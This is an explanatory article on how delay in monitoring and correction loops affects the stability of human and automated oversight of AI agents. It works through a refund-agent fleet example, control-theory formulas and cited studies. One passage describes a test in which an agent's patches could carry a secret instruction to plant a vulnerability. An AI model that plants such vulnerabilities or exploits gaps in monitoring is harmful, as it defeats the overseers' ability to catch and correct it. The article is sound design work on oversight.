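# Why adding delay to oversight or interaction loops can help or harm stability

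## Feedback loops and the places where delay enters

In control theory, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a controller observes a system and uses what it observes to correct the system's later behavior. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a payment system. Oversight of these agents is often a feedback loop too, in which people or monitoring software look at what the agents did and change what the agents may do next.

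Every such loop has some delay between a condition arising and a response to it taking effect. Delay can make an otherwise effective correction drive the system back and forth around its target. Elsewhere in the same loop, delay can leave time for a correction to take effect before any harm is done. The outcome depends on where the delay occurs, how strong the correction is and how the corrected system behaves. The mathematical results are old and have been proved for the models they describe. Experiments on AI agents are recent and few, so much of what can be said about delay in AI oversight still rests on analogy.

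### A reviewer and a fleet of agents

A company might use AI agents to handle refunds. Each evening, a reviewer checks an error monitor to see how many of every 1,000 actions were wrong. If the number is above 50, she tightens the agents' permissions by lowering their spending limit, removing tools and requiring sign-off for more actions. If it is below 50, she loosens the permissions so the agents can get more work done. In the terms of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* lecture notes, the agents are the plant (the system under control), the error monitor is the sensor, the reviewer is the controller, and the permission system is the actuator (the part that acts on the plant).

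The state of this loop is the fleet's current error rate, and the target is 50. Engineers call the difference between the two the error, but "excess" is less confusing here because the agents also make errors. The gain is the size of the correction per unit of observed excess. At a gain of 0.5, a reviewer who sees 20 wrong actions above the target makes a correction large enough to remove 10. Damping is the tendency of swings to shrink over time. The loop is stable if it returns to a steady state after a disturbance. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors, but for a loop this simple the two definitions cover the same cases.

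Researchers have built loops of this kind. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, attach a conservatism level λ to an agent. The higher λ is, the more heavily the concerns of a panel of weaker AI overseers count against a proposed action. After each action the controller applies the update

λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the target rate of harm and η is the gain. At a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the tightening that follows a single failure. The test used 300 software-repair tasks in which the agent's most thorough patch had an even chance of carrying a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability. With the 5% target, 5.0% of the selected patches were vulnerable, against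 55.0% with no constraint. The price was that the agent solved 14.3% of the tasks instead of 29.0%. In that test the controller learned of each loss at once.

Now give the refund reviewer old figures. Suppose a software update on day 0 pushes the fleet's rate from 50 to 70, that permissions move the rate by exactly the amount she intends, and that nothing else disturbs it. Then

excess tomorrow = excess today − gain × (excess *d* days ago),

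where *d* is the delay. With *d* = 0 she works from the figure for the day just ended, and with *d* = 1 from the day before.

| Day | Gain 1, no delay | Gain 0.5, one-day delay | Gain 1, one-day delay | Gain 1.2, one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
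| 6 | 50 | 48 | 70 | 88 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 76 |
| 8 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 30 |

With fresh figures, a gain of 1 is ideal because she sees 20 too many and removes 20. With a one-day delay, the same gain never lets the rate settle. On the evening of day 1 she receives the day-0 figure and removes 20, which makes the rate on day 2 exactly right. On the evening of day 2 she receives day 1's figure of 70 and removes another 20, although the excess has already gone. The rate drops to 30, she loosens too late and for too long, and the cycle repeats every six days. At a gain of 0.5 the swings die away, while at 1.2 each swing is larger than the last.

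The boundary at 1 does not depend on these particular numbers. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of AI agents whose beliefs a verifier corrects after a lag, and proves that with one round of delay the correction gain must stay below 1 for the system to be stable. The proof covers a linear model of the group and does not establish whether real language models follow that model. Lengthening the delay while holding the gain fixed can also make a loop unstable. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) shows this for a continuous version of the loop with a gain of 5. With no delay, the system approaches its target without oscillating. With a delay of 0.25 time units, it reaches the target through shrinking oscillations, and with a delay of 0.33, the oscillations grow. The critical delay, at which the loop first stops being stable, is therefore between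 0.25 and 0.33 time units.

### Four places for a delay

The reviewer's day of delay could come from several parts of the loop. Observing takes time, because the monitor has to work through the agents' logs and some errors surface only when a customer complains. Deciding takes time, especially when the case waits in a queue. The decision then takes time to take effect, because the permission system may update overnight and agents already at work may keep their old permissions until they finish. Åström and Murray describe similar delays in Internet traffic control, where controllers receive information about the network's state after one delay and their actions affect the network after another.

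These delays add up. If the monitor takes four hours, the reviewer six and the permission system two, the correction responds to conditions from twelve hours earlier. In a simple loop, cutting an hour from any of the three has the same effect.

Delay can also occur between an agent's decision to act and the act itself. Suppose an agent decides at 9 a.m. to pay out a large refund, and the reviewer's correction arrives at 9 p.m. If the payment goes through at once, the correction arrives twelve hours after the money left. If the company holds large refunds for twelve hours, the same correction arrives in time to cancel the payment. Delay in the agent's action gives the correction time to arrive, whereas delay in observing the agent, deciding on a correction or putting it into effect makes the correction late.

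The hold helps only if the monitor examines the intended refund before it is paid. A monitor that reads completed payments starts its four hours when the hold ends, so the correction comes as long after the payment as it would without the hold.

The effect of delay also depends on whether the AI is doing the correcting or being corrected. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) study AI agents that control a physical system. They add up the agent's latencies, from computing an action and calling tools to switching strategy and revising goals, and show that the total delay reduces the margin by which they can certify the loop as stable. Their condition is conservative, so a loop that fails it may still be stable, and their tests are simulations of small mathematical systems without a language model. A slow tool call therefore counts against stability when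 the agent is doing the correcting, but when the agent is being corrected, the same delay may postpone a harmful act until somebody can stop it.

### Slow in other ways

People use "delay" for several kinds of slowness that behave differently. Delay in the strict sense, called pure delay, shifts the whole response later without changing its size or shape. If the delay is one day, nothing happens for a day, and then the response unfolds as it otherwise would have.

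Unlike a delayed response, a gradual response starts at once but takes time to complete. Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2009), an introduction to the study of systems, uses a simulated car dealer to show why the difference matters. The dealer averages her sales over five days before she reacts, makes up one third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. When demand jumps by 10%, her stock of cars oscillates. She tries to fix this by reacting faster. Averaging over two days instead of five changes little, and if anything makes the swings slightly worse. Making up shortfalls in two days instead of three makes the swings much worse, while taking six days reduces them.

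In this last change, the dealer cut her gain from roughly a third of the shortfall per order to a sixth. The pure delay in her loop, the five days at the factory, did not change. *Thinking in Systems* calls the change a longer "response delay", which could lead a reader to think that adding delay cured the oscillation. An overseer who drew that lesson and waited three extra days before making each full-sized correction would make the results in the refund table worse.

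Infrequent sampling adds another kind of delay, which varies with when a fault begins. If a reviewer checks once a week, her figures grow staler until the next check, and a fault can go unseen for anywhere from almost no time to a full week, with an average of three and a half days. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a scheme with this kind of delay for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy skill by skill. The scheme computes how often humans had to correct the agent over a window of consecutive outputs, and its promotion checks use windows that do not overlap. With a window of 100 outputs, a promotion check cannot use the evidence from the first output until the other 99 are in.

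Finally, the response may start promptly but be limited in how far it can move per step, so large excesses take longer to correct than small ones. Overman and Bayati's update has this limit, since λ never moves by more than η after a single observed loss, however bad the action was. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an agent may take per hour, similarly restricts the agent instead of the correction.

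Real oversight combines all of these delays. The weekly check feeds a queue, and the queue feeds a gradual rollout. A remedy for one kind of delay, such as a lower gain or more frequent checks, may do nothing for another.

### Adjusting and stopping

Oscillation requires a correction that someone can reverse and repeat. If the company shuts its fleet down permanently, it can't make a second correction, so the shutdown can't start a cycle. Delaying the shutdown still allows more errors. A fleet that takes 600 actions an hour takes 7,200 more during a twelve-hour delay, and at 70 wrong per 1,000, about 500 of those are wrong. The shutdown itself may also be a mistake, and is more likely to be one if the company rushes it.

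Most of the "stops" that people propose for AI agents are not of this kind. In *Soei* (2026), a framework for checking the work of coding agents, an agent earns a level of autonomy through its test results and drops a level automatically when a metric passes a threshold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise lets an agent keep its access rights only while it maintains its trust metrics. If the same measurements can both demote an agent and restore it, they form a feedback loop with a few coarse settings, and delay can make the agent switch back and forth between them. *The Digital Apprentice* bases demotion on a rate over a whole window, so that ordinary noise in the outputs does not cause oscillation. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a rule with asymmetric thresholds for moving a running agent between levels of authority, under which the agent's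 authority in a given condition can depend on how it reached that condition.

### Stable, accurate, safe

A stable loop may well settle on a value other than its target. In the thermostat simulation in *Thinking in Systems*, the room temperature levels off a little below the 18°C setting because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace responds.

The refund reviewer avoids this fault because she keeps tightening for as long as any excess remains, which engineers call integral action. A colleague might instead set the strictness of permissions in proportion to the latest excess. If the unrestricted fleet runs at 90 wrong actions and he removes 0.6 for each one above 50, the rate settles at 75, where the excess of 25 removes 15 from the original 90. The loop is steady there, halfway between the unrestricted rate and 60. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook,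 notes that proportional correction "on its own does not force the error to zero".

Itkin's verifier has the same weakness. If faulty agents keep pulling the group towards a false belief, the group can converge to a steady error and still count as stable. Stronger verification shrinks this error, but delay limits how strong verification can be before the loop starts to oscillate. In his model, delayed verification can therefore make the group less accurate even when the loop does not oscillate.

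Integral action doesn't correct for a biased sensor. If the monitor misses a fifth of all wrong actions, the reviewer will steer the reported rate to 50 while the true rate is 62.5. Overman and Bayati show more generally that random errors in the observed losses matter less over time if they average out to zero, while errors that lean one way can leave a lasting gap as large as the errors themselves. Human reviewers are also sensors, and *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

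A correct average also doesn't imply a steady loop. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss comes to light within *D* steps, the delay adds at most about *D* divided by the number of actions so far to their bound on the average loss. A delay of 100 steps adds about one percentage point to the bound after 10,000 actions, and less after that. But a bound on the average is compatible with large swings. The reviewer with a gain of 1 and day-old figures averages exactly 50 over each six-day cycle while swinging between 70 and 30. These swings matter if the caution at 30 doesn't make up for the harm done at 70.

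An error rate does not fully measure safety, because it counts wrong actions without weighing how much harm each does. The refund loop counts fifty errors whether all of them are small overpayments or one of them empties an account. Overman and Bayati say their controller is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions.

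## Why late correction causes oscillation

The refund reviewer with day-old figures removed the same excess twice. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* describes a similar case, in which a walker notices a mark on the ground too late, steps past it and has to turn back. In the simplest model of such a loop, exact thresholds determine whether the correction doesn't overshoot, overshoots by less each time or overshoots by more each time.

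### The two thresholds

Let x be the excess at time t. An overseer removes it at rate k, working from a figure that is τ old:

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ),

where x′ is the rate at which the excess changes. The gain k is now a rate, so an overseer with k = 0.5 per day who sees a constant excess of 20 removes 10 a day. Only the product kτ affects the pattern. An overseer who is twice as slow and half as forceful gets the same curve, stretched over twice the time.

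Suppose the excess swings around zero in a regular wave. A downward push shrinks the swing while the excess is above zero and enlarges it while the excess is below zero. With current figures, the overseer always pushes the right way. With figures a quarter of a cycle old, she pushes the right way half the time, so the good and bad pushes cancel and the swing stays the same size. If the figures are a little older than that, she pushes the wrong way more than half the time and the swing grows.

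The length of that quarter cycle depends on the gain, k. A wave with angular frequency ω (in radians per unit of time, with 2π radians to a cycle) has a peak rate of change of ω times its height. Only the correction changes the excess in this loop, and it peaks at k times the height, so a wave that keeps its size must have ω = k. A quarter of its cycle lasts (π/2)/k. The swings keep their size when the delay τ equals this quarter cycle, so kτ = π/2, about 1.57, and a full cycle takes four times the delay.

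Overshoot begins well before that. To return to zero without crossing it, the excess has to settle into a steady decline, shrinking as e^(−rt) for some rate r. The old figure is then e^(rτ) times the current one, so r = k e^(rτ), or k = r e^(−rτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ), at r = 1/τ. If kτ is above 1/e, about 0.37, no steady decline satisfies the equation and the excess has to cross zero.

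Haskovec (2020) describes three regimes, which depend on kτ, in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*. When kτ is at most 1/e, an excess that starts from a constant level falls to zero without overshooting. When kτ is between 1/e and π/2, the excess overshoots, but the swings die away. When kτ is above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

With a one-day delay, the reviewer can remove up to 0.37 of the reported excess per day without overshooting, and the loop is stable up to 1.57 per day. Swings fade more slowly as the gain approaches that upper limit. At a gain of 1 per day, each swing is about 22% as large as the one a cycle earlier. At 1.5, it is about 88% as large, and after four weeks the swings are still at 40% of their original size. With a one-week delay, the two limits would fall to 0.05 and 0.22 per day.

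By the same arithmetic, the loop with a gain of 5 in *Control Theory Tutorial* has a critical delay of π/10, or about 0.314 time units.

These results are theorems about the equation. In a real fleet, the error rate cannot fall below zero, so swings that grow forever in the equation would reach a limit and stay large.

They also assume a pure delay. If the monitor instead reports a running average in which older data count exponentially less, with an average age of one day, the excess starts to oscillate at a lower gain, 0.25 per day instead of 0.37. This matches the condition Haskovec quotes for this case. But the oscillations don't grow at any gain. With an average age of 1/λ, the equation for the loop's growth rates s is s² + λs + kλ = 0, and because its coefficients are all positive, every disturbance eventually dies away. The average includes some fresh information, which is enough to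 keep this loop stable.

### Counting in rounds

Most oversight runs in rounds, such as a daily report or a weekly meeting. The refund table in the previous section used a recurrence for such rounds, which computes each day's excess from earlier ones. Itkin gives the exact stability limit for this recurrence. The loop is stable as long as the gain per round, g, is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the age of the figures in rounds.

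The quarter-cycle argument also gives this formula. The change between one round and the next is centred half a round after the current figure, so a correction based on a figure δ rounds old is effectively δ + ½ rounds late. If the wave advances by an angle θ each round, a quarter-cycle lag means (δ + ½)θ = π/2, so θ = π/(2δ + 1). The largest change between rounds is 2 sin(θ/2) times the wave's height, and at the limit the gain must equal this multiple. Substituting the value of θ gives the formula.

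Similar algebra gives the highest gain without overshoot, δ^δ/(δ + 1)^(δ + 1), where 0^0 counts as 1.

| Age of the information | Highest gain without overshoot | Gain at which stability ends | Length of the cycle at that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 round | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 rounds | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 rounds | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

The second row matches the refund table, including the six-day cycle at a gain of 1. Because the daily reviewer corrects only once a day, her lag is closer to a day and a half. That extra half round also explains why she loses stability at a gain of 1, although the continuous equation stays stable up to 1.57.

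Checking more often does not help much if the figures stay old. Suppose the reviewer moves from daily to hourly corrections while the monitor still takes a day. Her information is now 24 rounds old instead of one, and the limit on each correction drops from 1 to 0.064. She can safely correct somewhat more per day in total, but each correction has to be about sixteen times smaller. If she keeps making corrections of the size she made daily, the loop becomes highly unstable.

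### Training on stale gradients

The same recurrence appears in the training of neural networks. A network learns by taking steps against the gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. When many machines share the work, some gradients are computed from an older version of the network. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analyses the simplest case, a single parameter with a bowl-shaped error curve. The gain is the step size times the curvature, and the paper derives the same sine formula for its limit. In a simulation with a delay of ten steps, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.15, training diverged at a gain of 0.2. In a regression with twelve parameters, the largest workable step size also fell in inverse proportion to the delay.

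A recent result on language models has the same form but probably a different cause. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A copy of the model generated the answers, and they refreshed it only every S updates. Across their main grid of settings, every run in which S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 millionths remained stable, and every run at 3.2 millionths or more collapsed. So stability again depended on keeping the product of delay and step size below a limit. But they attribute the collapse to a self-reinforcing drift in one direction, whereas the recurrence describes overcorrection back and forth. Their result supports the trade-off between delay and step size but doesn't show that late correction caused the collapse.

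### Phase margin

The refund fleet is unusually simple because its error rate only accumulates the reviewer's corrections. Most systems add lags of their own, which engineers account for with the phase margin.

A small, regular swing in the system's behaviour passes through the monitor and controller and comes back as a correction, which produces a swing of its own. In a typical loop, slow swings come back larger because the corrections have time to build up, and fast ones come back smaller. At a frequency in between, called the crossover frequency, the swing comes back the same size. If it also comes back late enough for the correction to reinforce the original swing, the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take at this frequency before that happens.

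A pure delay leaves a swing's size alone and adds lag in proportion to its frequency. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the rule that a delay cuts the phase margin by the crossover frequency times the delay. The margin runs out when

critical delay = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency.

In the simple loop above, the crossover frequency is k and the phase margin is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. Dividing the margin by the frequency gives π/(2k) again. *Stability margins*, a teaching page, describes a loop with a phase margin of about 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of about 0.8 radians per second, which can tolerate roughly one second of extra delay. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, each has its own phase margin, and the smallest quotient of margin and frequency is the limit on added delay.

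A phase margin of 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle. If a cycle at the crossover frequency takes a week, the loop can tolerate another 21 hours of delay before it becomes unstable. A loop that is twice as responsive, with the same phase margin, can tolerate only 10.5 hours. In the MIT example, the loop had no upper limit on its gain until an added delay imposed a limit of 2.26.

To apply this formula to a fleet of agents, a company needs to know how the error rate responds when permissions change at different speeds. It could measure this by slightly tightening and loosening permissions on a schedule and recording how much the error rate changes in response, and after how long. Without that measurement, the company can use the formula to understand why a faster loop tolerates less delay, but not to calculate the tolerable delay in hours.

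### Errors that grow by themselves

In all these examples, an excess that nobody corrects stays where it is. Some faults spread instead. One agent may copy a bad instruction into notes that others read, or a compromised agent may compromise its neighbours. If the excess grows at rate a when left alone, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ).

The gain now has a floor as well as a ceiling, because a correction weaker than the growth never catches up. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the critical delay for any gain above a:

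critical delay = arccos(a/k) ÷ √(k² − a²).

The longest delay the loop can tolerate without becoming unstable is greatest when the correction strength k is barely above the fault's growth rate a, and even then it stays below 1/a. For a fault that doubles every two hours, a is ln 2 divided by 2, or 0.35 per hour, so the delay must stay below 2.9 hours.

| Gain | Time to halve the excess if there were no delay | Critical delay |
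|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times a | 20 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 times a | 2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 5 times a | 30 minutes | 48 minutes |

To tolerate nearly three hours of delay, an overseer has to correct so weakly that the fault barely shrinks. Correcting more strongly reduces the delay the overseer can tolerate. At a delay of 2.9 hours, the minimum correction needed to shrink the fault equals the maximum that keeps the loop stable, so no proportional correction works.

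A more elaborate controller can do better by using the trend and history of the readings as well as the latest one. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove a limit for every linear time-invariant controller, meaning one whose response scales with what it observes and whose rule never changes. A controller's delay margin is the longest delay at which it keeps the loop stable, provided it also does so at every shorter delay. If an error grows at rate a, no linear time-invariant controller has a delay margin above 2/a, which is 5.8 hours for the fault that doubles every two hours.

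When the system has only one growing error and does not initially respond in the wrong direction, a controller can get arbitrarily close to the limit. But Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to show this may handle disturbances or changes in gain poorly, and they do not offer it as a practical design. The usable limit is therefore lower than 5.8 hours.

Corrections that make matters worse at first lower the limit further. For instance, tighter permissions might cause a burst of failed retries before the error rate falls. Control engineers describe this initial wrong-way response with a number z, which is smaller when the response is slower. For a single error growing at rate a, with z greater than a, the limit is 2/a − 2/z. In the worked example in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019), z is nearly a hundred times the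 growth rate, so the limit falls only from 18.5 to 18.3. For the two-hour fault, a z of 1 per hour would lower the limit from 5.8 hours to 3.8.

People face the same kind of limit when they balance a stick on a fingertip. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it requires faster reactions. Balogh (2024), in *Parametric analysis of the admissible control-loop delay during balancing*, reports that people typically react in about 230 milliseconds and cannot balance a stick shorter than about 40 centimetres. For a 40-centimetre stick pinned at its base, with a controller that uses both the angle and its rate of change, Balogh's formula gives a maximum allowable delay of 233 milliseconds. The match is this close partly by luck, because a fingertip is not a fixed pin, but people do fail at roughly the stick length the theory predicts.

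The 5.8-hour limit applies only to a single fixed rule that must cope with any delay from zero upwards. An overseer who knows the delay exactly can design for that one delay, and Middleton and Miller cite earlier work showing that controllers whose rule varies periodically can achieve any delay margin. The theorem also doesn't cover shutting the fleet down. But no method can stop a fault from growing before the first response takes effect. With a twelve-hour delay, a fault that doubles every two hours is 64 times its original size by then.

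### Correcting less

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy and needs no model of the system beyond a rough idea of the delay, but it makes disturbances last longer.

The refund fleet takes 600 actions an hour, or 14,400 a day, so a software update that adds 20 errors per 1,000 actions initially causes 288 extra wrong actions a day. In the version for rounds, the total excess over all days equals the initial daily excess divided by the gain. With day-old figures, the highest gain that avoids overshoot is 0.25, and the fleet makes about 1,150 extra wrong actions in total. With five-day-old figures, the gain has to fall to 0.067 to avoid overshoot, and the total rises to about 4,300.

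A lower gain also leaves a larger error when conditions steadily worsen. Suppose harder cases push the error rate up by 2 per 1,000 every day. The loop is stable at gains of both 0.25 and 0.067, but the rate settles above the target, at the point where each day's correction equals each day's rise. That point is 8 per 1,000 above the target at a gain of 0.25 and 30 per 1,000 above it at 0.067.

Training has the same problem. Dividing the step size by the delay prevents divergence, but Yang and colleagues noted that it makes the steps very small. Lowering the gain by too little can make an unstable setting look stable for a while. In the runs that collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments, halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse.

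Correcting more gently may not restore stability when a fault grows on its own. The gain has to stay above the fault's growth rate, and if the delay is already too long for a gain that high, gentler correction only makes the fault grow more slowly.

### Predicting the present

The reviewer could also keep her gain and stop counting the same excess twice. On the evening of day 2, she reads that the rate was 70 on day 1. She also knows that she removed 20 on the evening of day 1, after that figure was recorded. If she subtracts that correction, she predicts a current excess of zero and leaves the permissions alone. With a gain of 1 and day-old figures, the rate then goes from 70 on day 1 to 50 on day 2 and stays there. Her extra wrong actions fall to about 580, half the number at a gain of 0.25.

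Her method is a small version of the Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto J. M. Smith proposed in 1957. The controller contains a model of the system and of the delay, and uses it to work out what its recent corrections will do before the measurements can show it. In *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023), the formulas show why this works. If C is the controller designed for a system H₀ without delay, the predictor turns the whole loop's response into

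C H₀ ÷ (1 + C H₀), followed by the delay.

The fraction is the response the loop would have without delay. The delay still makes everything happen later, but it no longer affects the loop's stability if the model is exact.

If the model is wrong, prediction can be worse than making no prediction. Suppose the monitor slows down and its figures are now two days old, but the reviewer still believes they are one day old. She subtracts a correction that does not match the figure she sees. The rate holds at 70 through day 2, reaches 50 on days 3 and 4, and then starts to swing. It is 90 on day 10 and 10 on day 11. In the long run, the swings grow by about 32% a day. If she made no prediction, with the same gain of 1 and the same two-day-old figures, the rate would still be unstable, but the swings would grow by only about 15% a day.

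Other mistakes matter less in this example. The reviewer's predictor remains stable until permissions have twice the effect she expects. If she lowers her gain to 0.5, the loop stays stable even with the wrong delay. She can therefore combine prediction with a lower gain, and the gain she can safely use depends on how well she knows the delay.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) proves a general condition for stability. The loop is stable if the difference between the real system and the model, weighted by how strongly the controller reacts, is below 1 at every frequency. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof assumes a linear system that is stable on its own. Under this condition, a slow, gentle controller can tolerate more model error than a fast one. For AI agents, the model may not stay accurate for long, since a software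 update can change both how many errors the fleet makes and how it responds to tighter permissions.

Assuming that the system is stable on its own also excludes the faults for which delay is most dangerous. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) explains that a Smith predictor cannot stabilize an unstable system, although it can handle one that only accumulates its corrections, as the refund fleet does. For errors that grow on their own, Kunisch and Rodrigues use a different kind of predictor. It starts from the latest estimate of the system's state and projects it forward by the length of the delay, including the corrections already on their way. Because it restarts from new measurements each time, its mistakes do not build up indefinitely. It still requires the delay and the growth rate, and any error in the starting estimate grows along with the fault. With a six-hour delay and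 a fault that doubles every two hours, a monitor that is off by 5 errors per 1,000 produces a forecast that is off by 40 per 1,000.

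## How an added delay can calm a loop

A predictor needs a model of the system it corrects. A controller can learn where a system is heading without a model if it keeps an old reading and compares it with the current one. Let x(t) be a pendulum's position now and x(t − τ) its position a time τ earlier. Then

x(t) − x(t − τ) ≈ τ × the rate of change of x,

provided τ is short compared with a swing.

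Damping depends on the direction of motion. A photograph of a pendulum shows where it is, but not whether it is swinging out or back. A controller that uses only the current position can push towards the centre, but this slows the pendulum on the way out and speeds it up by the same amount on the way back, so the swings never shrink. To shrink them, the controller has to push against the motion, as friction does.

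Engineers usually add such a push by measuring speed or by differentiating the position signal. Suh and Bien (1979), in *Proportional minus delay controller*, showed that a delayed position reading can replace the derivative. They call this "averaged derivative action", because the difference between two readings, divided by the time between them, is the average speed over that interval. Averaging also makes the method less sensitive to fast noise. If a sensor jitters by up to 1 millimetre, the difference is wrong by at most 2 millimetres, while the error in the derivative grows without limit as the jitter gets faster. Suh and Bien (1980), in *Use of time-delay actions in the controller design*, found that their controller could outperform the conventional one on a score that weights errors more heavily the longer they persist.

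### The calculation

Consider the equation

x″(t) = −2x(t) + x(t − τ),

where x″ is the acceleration. With no delay, the right-hand side is −x(t), and the system swings for ever in cycles of 2π, or 6.28 time units. With a delay, the same equation can be written as

x″(t) = −x(t) − [x(t) − x(t − τ)].

The first term pulls the system towards the centre. For short delays, the bracket is roughly τ times the speed, so it acts as friction of strength τ.

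That approximation fails for longer delays, but an exact version exists for a steady swing. If the system swings at angular frequency ω, then

x(t − τ) = cos(ωτ) x(t) − (sin(ωτ) ÷ ω) x′(t).

The cosine term only changes the strength of the pull towards the centre. The sine term acts as friction, which is positive as long as the delay is shorter than half a cycle. When the delay is exactly half a cycle, the old position is the mirror image of the current one and the friction disappears. The equation is then x″ = −3x, whose solutions oscillate at ω = √3, so half a cycle lasts π/√3, or about 1.81 time units.

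A system like this can switch between shrinking and growing swings only at a delay where swings can stay the same size. No delay between 0 and 1.81 allows this, so the swings shrink throughout that range, which is the loop's stability window. Just beyond 1.81, the friction is negative and the swings grow. With these gains, the loop never becomes stable again at longer delays, although with weaker feedback, stable ranges can return.

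| Delay | Length of a cycle | Size of each swing compared with one cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 19% |
| 1 | 4.19 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3.53 | 56% |
| 1.81 | 3.63 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.71 | 126% |

Atay (1997), in *Stability, Feedback, and Delays*, proved that for equations of this form, no gain on the position reading can make the swings die away if there is no delay. Adding a delay always makes this possible for some gain, unless the delay is a whole number of half-cycles of the uncontrolled system. At those delays the old reading is either the same as the current one or its negative, so comparing them does not show the direction of motion.

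The sign of the delayed term matters as much as its timing. In the example, the delayed term pushes the system towards where it was a moment ago, while the pull to the centre depends on a current reading. If a controller delays the pull to the centre instead, so that x″(t) = −x(t − τ), a short delay acts as negative friction and the swings grow. *Delayed Feedback Control near Hopf Bifurcation* (2008) likewise shows that delayed position feedback can stabilize or destabilize a system whose stability would not change under the same kind of feedback without delay.

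Whether a delay helps also depends on what the controller can act on. *Quantum proportional-integral (PI) control* (2020) reports that, for an oscillator, the best delay was zero when the controller could act on both position and momentum. When it could act only through position, it needed an estimate of momentum, which it got from a reading a quarter of a cycle old.

### Balancing a pendulum by position alone

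An upright pendulum falls away from the vertical, which in suitable units means x″ = x. A correction of −2x turns this into x″ = −x, so the pendulum swings around the vertical forever instead of falling. Subtracting the difference x(t) − x(t − τ) as well gives the equation worked out above. *Balancing the inverted pendulum using position feedback* (Atay, 1999) showed that position readings alone can balance a pendulum in this way, with the delay replacing a derivative term. *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* gives a similar result for a pendulum on a moving cart. No undelayed feedback of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle can stabilize it, but adding delayed copies of both readings can.

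For a 40-centimetre stick pinned at its base, one time unit is about 0.165 seconds, so the deliberate delay can be up to 0.30 seconds if the controller also has a current reading. If both readings arrive late, each unit of unavoidable delay removes about twice as much friction as a unit of deliberate delay adds. With a deliberate delay of one time unit and the same gains, the loop becomes unstable once both readings are an extra 0.24 units late. For the stick, that is 39 milliseconds, far less than the roughly 230 milliseconds people take to react.

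A loop that already has one delay can sometimes benefit from another. *Approaches toward Understanding Delay-Induced Stability and Instability* (Menon and Cain, 2021) gives an example in which deliberately adding a second delay stabilizes an equation that was unstable with its original delay. The second delay has to suit the first, and lengthening the first doesn't stabilize the equation.

### Loops without momentum

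The refund fleet's error rate has no momentum, unlike a pendulum, which keeps moving after a push ends. Changing the fleet's permissions changes the error rate directly, and the rate then stays at its new level.

In that loop, comparing old readings can reduce stability. Suppose the reviewer's figures are a day old, and she allows for the delay by assuming that the latest daily change continued for one more day. Her highest stable gain falls from 1 to 0.62, because the figures already contain the effects of her own corrections and projecting those effects forward exaggerates them.

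The result changes if she uses up-to-date figures each evening to adjust how fast the permissions tighten, and the tightening continues at that pace until she changes it. If she speeds it up or slows it down by half the current excess, the error rate swings around 50 indefinitely. If she also responds to half the change since yesterday, the swings shrink by about 29% a day. Yesterday's figure helps because comparing it with today's shows how much tightening is already under way.

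Responding too strongly to the trend is also risky. *Analysis and Design of Strongly Stabilizing PID Controllers for Time-Delay Systems* (2020) analyses loops in which a correction immediately changes the rate of change that the controller is responding to. If the gain around that inner loop is above 1, any additional delay, however short, makes the system unstable. Estimating this rate from the difference between two readings can also destabilise such systems, even when the readings are taken very close together.

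### Correcting towards the previous cycle

Sometimes the goal is a regular cycle instead of a steady value. In 1992, the physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a correction of the form

K × [x(t − T) − x(t)],

where T is the length of the desired cycle and K is the gain. The controller pushes the system towards where it was one cycle earlier. When the system repeats itself exactly, the two readings are equal and the correction vanishes. *Refuting the odd number limitation of time-delayed feedback control* notes that this leaves the original cycle unaltered, and that the method has worked in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine.

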